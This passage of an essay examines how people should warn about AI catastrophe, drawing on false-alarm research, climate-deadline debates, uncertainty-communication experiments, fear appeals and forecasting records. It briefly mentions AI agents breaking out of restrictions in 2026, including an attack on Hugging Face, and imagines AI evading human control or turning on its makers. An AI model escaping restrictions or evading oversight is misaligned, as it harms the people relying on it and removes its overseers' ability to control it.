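Even a small loss of trust therefore matters much more than the wasted trip. Grace's 99 false alarms are acceptable only if people keep responding as they did at first. Failing to warn can also reduce trust. A survey cited by Lim and colleagues found that both false alarms and tornadoes without a warning lowered people's trust in the Weather Service. If an unannounced wolf also reduced later responses by 10%, the threshold in the fourth row would fall from 10% to about 9%.

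In LeClerc and Joslyn's game, salting costs a fifth of the penalty for leaving ice unsalted, so it pays when the chance of ice is above 20%. Good advice to salt will therefore often be followed by no ice, and a false-alarm rate of 64% does not mean that the advice was bad. The version with more false alarms had eleven extra recommendations to salt, of which two (18%) were correct. That is just below the point at which salting pays, even before counting any lost trust.

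Browning's warning fails the test by a huge margin. Spence and colleagues put the economic impact of the episode at many tens of millions of dollars. If it was $50 million and the true chance of the earthquake was 1 in 60,000, the preparations would have had to prevent $3 trillion of harm in the event of an earthquake to be worth it. Browning's estimate of 50% would have justified almost any precaution, so the case for preparing depended on whether that estimate was right.

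### What this means for warnings about AI

By Huw Price's principle, even a tiny chance that AI could kill everyone would justify a warning that people could heed with little sacrifice. The principle is harder to apply to AI than the fable suggests, because the villagers only have to walk up a hill. Asking companies to test their systems more carefully is fairly cheap. Asking governments to halt AI development would also delay any medicines and economic growth from AI, so justifying a halt takes a much higher probability of catastrophe or much better evidence.

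In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, one boy gives all the warnings, but many people warn about AI. The public may not distinguish between them, so a careless prediction can bring attention to the group that makes it while reducing trust in all the others, including those who warn later.

About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which probably helps keep people's trust. People who warn of human extinction cannot earn trust that way, but some smaller warnings about AI have come true. People who had warned for years that AI agents might break out of their restrictions could point to several cases in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

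Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how a failed prediction about AI affects trust in the person who made it or in other people who warn about AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested how headlines about extinction affect people's worries, but not what happens when a predicted date passes. Researchers could adapt LeClerc and Joslyn's method by showing people a series of dated AI forecasts, some of which fail, and measuring how much they believe the next one from the same forecaster and from a different one. Without this measurement, nobody can tell which row of the table applies to AI.

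## How to warn about AI when the date is uncertain

People who think AI is dangerous have to decide whether to name a year, how much doubt to admit, how frightening to sound and what to ask of their readers, without knowing how much trust they would lose if a prediction failed. Climate campaigners and health officials faced most of these choices earlier, and researchers have tested some of the answers.

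### Naming a year

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Headlines took the early end of that range and reported that twelve years were left to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how a vague danger became a date. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and later expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, so a temperature limit implies a fixed emissions budget. Dividing the remaining budget by annual emissions gives the time left.

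Asayama and colleagues think the climate deadline was a mistake. The harms of climate change mostly arrive gradually, so people who expect sudden catastrophe may see the date pass quietly and stop believing climate scientists. Politicians can also extend a deadline they can't meet. They can let the temperature exceed the limit for a while and count only the year it comes back down, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which postpones the deadline without cutting emissions. A countdown draws attention away from whether policies are fair, and governments can use talk of emergency to excuse authoritarian measures. But Asayama and colleagues concede that the deadline may have added urgency, since a youth climate movement followed it.

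Some climate deadlines have already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at "Three years to safeguard our climate", a 2017 essay in *Nature* in which seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the world's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not fall after 2020. In *Deadline-ism*, the geographer Mike Hulme discusses a campaign that counted down 100 months. He sees no meaningful sense in which limiting warming to 2°C was likely on the last day of the countdown and unlikely the day after.

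People who defend deadlines usually mean planning targets, as the climate blog HotWhopper (2019) does. Staying below 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 45% by 2030 and to net zero by 2050, while accepting more warming allows later dates. Missing such a target has consequences, but the target is not a prediction that the world will end that year.

The evidence also supports deadlines more than their critics expected. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 people. One group read an article with the twelve-year deadline, another read one that mentioned the deadline and refuted it, and a third read nothing. Compared with the third group, the first group saw climate change as more severe, felt more able to do something about it, and gave more support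 to political action. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of despair. But they measured opinions before the 2030 deadline, and the cry-wolf objection is about opinions after a deadline passes. The refutation also made people feel more able to help, so some of the benefit didn't depend on the deadline.

King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that "within 20 years" makes an environmental threat feel more urgent than "by 2046" and wins more support for action. However, "within 20 years" means a later date each time someone repeats it. Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" meant by 2036 when he wrote it, but someone reading it in 2030 could take it to mean 2040. A warning can avoid this by giving both the time span and the year.

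The comparison with AI is imperfect. Extinction would be much more like a cliff edge than climate change is, so that objection is weaker. But the climate deadline came from a measured carbon budget and a measured rate of emissions, and no AI forecaster has anything as solid. A bare year for an AI catastrophe therefore has the deadline's weaknesses with less science behind it. A year for action, such as a date by which governments should have testing laws in place, is easier to defend, because people can set it to be ready in time without knowing when the danger will come.

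### Admitting doubt

Experts often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, some participants read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. A second group read the same figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read it with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

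The range lowered trust in the number only a little, while the vague sentence lowered it considerably. Later in the series, van der Bles and colleagues added a range to a live BBC News article, which did not significantly affect readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in twelve countries. They used the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care (17%, with a range of 10% to 34%). The researchers then gave 2,309 British adults a figure for daily deaths in either the past week or the coming week. The table shows the change in trust, on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read only the number.

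| Experiment | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a vague caveat | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21 (not significant) | −1.01 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, twelve countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 |
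| Kerr and colleagues, British adults | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.36 | No significant change | No significant change |

The British experiment is the closest to an AI warning because half the participants read a forecast. Giving a range did no more harm to the forecast than to a present fact. But the forecast covered a single week and was about deaths that officials were already counting. Someone who gives a probability of extinction over ten years asks for much more trust, and these experiments did not test a warning like that.

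Admitting doubt does not seem to raise or lower trust in the speaker. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they can't show what happens when people already like or dislike the speaker.

Admitting uncertainty helps later, if the speaker turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a statement by a fictitious health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. Participants then learned that the statement was wrong. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), people lost less trust in the authority if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication,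 trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from another team, about vaccines that worked less well than a government representative had first said. These studies are the best evidence that admitting uncertainty protects a warner when the predicted date passes without the event. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants in both studies had received false reassurance. People who received a false alarm might be relieved, as many were after tornado warnings.

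How a warner expresses the doubt also matters. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (Howe, MacInns and colleagues, 2019) found that people trusted scientists more when they gave a best and worst case for sea-level rise, such as one foot and four feet. Trust fell when the scientists added that storms could make the effects worse in ways they could not fully predict. Disagreement between experts is the hardest kind of doubt to admit. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that reports of disagreement never had a positive effect on audiences, and *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a small average harm of 0.12 standard deviations. Experts disagree a great deal about AI, so an honest warner has to say so and accept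 this harm. Concealing the disagreement would not work for long anyway, because Marcus and others contradict the warnings on television and in newsletters.

### Uncertain claims travel less far

Rode and Fischbeck found that climate predictions mentioning uncertainty had fewer search results, but fame could explain the difference. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) have better evidence in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. They used software to rate the certainty of over two million tweets about research findings, then compared tweets by the same person. A tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than that person's average got about 4% fewer retweets. People who were habitually more uncertain, by the same measure, got about 10% fewer.

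Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write a confident and a hesitant version of each of ten tweets and showed them to 292 people, who were less willing to share the hesitant ones. This shows that the hesitant wording itself reduced willingness to share, although the effect was small (0.22 standard deviations).

Losing 4% of a tweet's reach seems acceptable if it lets the writer state their uncertainty accurately. Follower count affects reach far more, and Hubinger's hedged estimate still got 40 million views. The hesitant tweets used phrases such as "might potentially", which resemble the vague caveat in the trust experiments. Nobody seems to have tested whether "a 10% to 30% chance" also spreads less than "will", or whether readers take a number as a sign of confidence.

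### Slogans and buried numbers

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) compares three ways of saying that AI could kill people. Posters by the protest group Stop AI read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on the AI Futures Project's November update, estimated in a long post that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that AI would stop people from living normally within a year. Hubinger gave his ">10%" in one flat sentence.

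Wennerberg does not judge whether any of them is right. He complains that Shlegeris hid the danger behind dry qualifiers, and that Hubinger reported possible extinction as though it were a fun fact about his colleagues. He thinks a person who really expected this would be terrified, so a calm tone makes people doubt that the speaker means it. People do not doubt the sincerity of Stop AI's members, some of whom chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

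This explains part of the public's disbelief, but it is unfair in places. Wennerberg writes of a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, which neither researcher said. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Shlegeris's 20% includes wars and the release of biological weapons that most people would survive. Calm is also normal in people who deal with danger for a living, such as surgeons and air accident investigators. The slogan's worse fault is that "will" implies a certainty that few people who study the subject have.

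A long, balanced discussion can still frighten people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event with a talk on extinction risk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had come to hear about the subject and started with a very high estimate, and those who already knew the most about it changed their minds least.

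A warner can easily avoid burying the probability by stating it in ordinary words in the opening sentence and leaving the assumptions for later. To answer Wennerberg's doubt about sincerity, a warner can mention a real sacrifice, such as the shares that Jacob Coxon gave up.

### What people are supposed to do

A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini thought Coxon had failed to answer this question. He didn't name a project for companies to cancel, a law for politicians to pass or an executive who should resign, and he published no emails or screenshots to support his account. She expected him to cause more anxiety than change. Her criticism is slightly harsh, since Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving AI models, but her friend can't impose one.

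Health researchers have studied this problem for decades. A fear appeal is a message that frightens people about a threat and recommends an action against it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the usual theory. Frightened people who believe that the action works, and that they can take it, try to control the danger. Those who doubt either try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

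Most of the evidence fits this theory. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* pools many experiments and finds that making people feel more at risk generally had small effects by itself. Effects were largest when researchers also strengthened people's belief that the remedy worked and that they could carry it out, at 0.98 standard deviations for intentions and 0.45 for behavior. Campaigners who measure success by opinion polls may therefore overestimate how much they change behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured whether people got vaccinated found no difference.

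AI is a hard case for this kind of message because a reader can get vaccinated in an afternoon but can't stop a company from training a model. A warner can ask people to write to a politician about a named bill, and they can do that, but many will doubt that it works. A specific request also gives opponents something to attack besides the risk. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests limiting this by giving forecasts as numbers and advice as a reasoned argument. People tend to hear words such as "likely" as recommendations as well as forecasts. If the two are separate, a reader can reject the bill and still accept the probability.

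### Tying action to capability

Some proposals tie action to what AI can do instead of to a date. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

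A trigger of this kind cannot expire. If progress is fast, the rule applies early, and if progress is slow, the rule does not yet apply and nobody has raised a false alarm. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 and people who expect it in 2070 can support the same rule, because they disagree only about when it will take effect.

The rule still needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from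 rewards for success.

"Adequate safeguards" is even vaguer, and it matters who decides what is adequate. Companies can also abandon a trigger when it becomes inconvenient, much as Asayama and colleagues feared politicians would move climate deadlines. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Triggers also convey little urgency to non-experts. Asayama and colleagues note that this is why people converted temperature limits and carbon budgets into years. The same will probably happen to AI triggers. Suppose companies agree on a limit at tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, and the best models manage 25. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the limit is three doublings or about eleven months away, and somebody will soon publish a countdown. The conversion is harmless if people remember that the countdown depends on the doubling time.

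### Keeping a record

Rode and Fischbeck found that predictions of climate apocalypse made before 2000 put it 22 years ahead on average, and later ones put it 21 years ahead. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they advise making smaller predictions, regularly and over shorter periods, and stating how uncertain they are. Rode says that if you want people to believe big predictions, "you first need to convince them ...".

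Surprisingly few predictions are needed to distinguish justified confidence from guessing. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty predictions, each with 80% confidence. If that confidence is justified, the forecaster has a 91% chance of getting at least fourteen right. Someone who is guessing, with an even chance of being right each time, has about a 6% chance of doing that well. Readers could therefore learn a good deal from twenty predictions about the next year of AI, provided the forecaster publishes them all beforehand and lets someone else score them, unlike Kurzweil, who scored his own.

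A good forecasting record is limited evidence here, because AI has never caused the kind of event that people are warning about. Fischbeck points out that climate forecasters often go wrong when they predict how a physical change, such as rising seas, will affect people, because people adapt. Someone who predicts AI test scores well may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a capable machine will turn on its makers. Forecasters should therefore state beforehand what would show that they were wrong about the danger, as well as about the speed of progress.

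### A warning rewritten

An invented warning might read: "AI will kill everyone by 2030. Shut it down now." A version that follows the evidence could be:

> I think there is a 10% to 30% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by the end of 2036 if governments do nothing. This is my judgement, and some experts think the chance is close to zero. I worry most about AI that can do AI research without human help, which I give a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If it doesn't, I was wrong about the speed, and I will say so here. If companies use such AI for five years and independent testers never catch it evading human control, I was wrong about the danger. I hope you will ask your representative for a law that bars companies from using such a system until outside testers have examined it. My last twenty predictions are on this page, scored by someone who disagrees with me.

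The rewritten warning loses a lot. It has about 150 words, while the original has ten and fits on a poster. Its date is six years later, its admission that experts disagree will make some readers trust it less, and many will stop at "10%" and feel relieved. Wennerberg would probably still wonder how someone who believed it could write so carefully. Critics would find it harder to refute, since humanity's survival in 2031 would not disprove it, though they could check its prediction for 2029 much sooner than the one about extinction.

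Journalists will shorten the warning, so the author should write a short version too: "There is a 10% to 30% chance that AI kills most of us by 2036, so outsiders should test it before companies use it to build anything stronger." This keeps the probability, the date and the request, and fits in a post on X. It leaves out what would show the warning to be wrong, so the post should link to that.

### A promise rewritten

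Altman's forecast that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 does badly on the same tests. It gives a year, but "might" could mean 10% or 90%. He did not say how many agents would have to join or what would show that he was wrong, so nobody could refute his claim in June 2025 that such agents had arrived.

A testable version might have given a 60% chance that, by the end of 2025, one in twenty of OpenAI's business customers would use an agent that finished a whole task every day without help, as counted by an outside auditor, though this would impress investors much less. Promises to cure all diseases need even more work to make them testable, since they usually have no date. A company could start by naming one disease and the year by which it expects a regulator to approve a treatment, because regulators publish their approvals.

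Companies can also back their promises with money. A company confident about next year's agents could offer customers a refund if the agents fall short.
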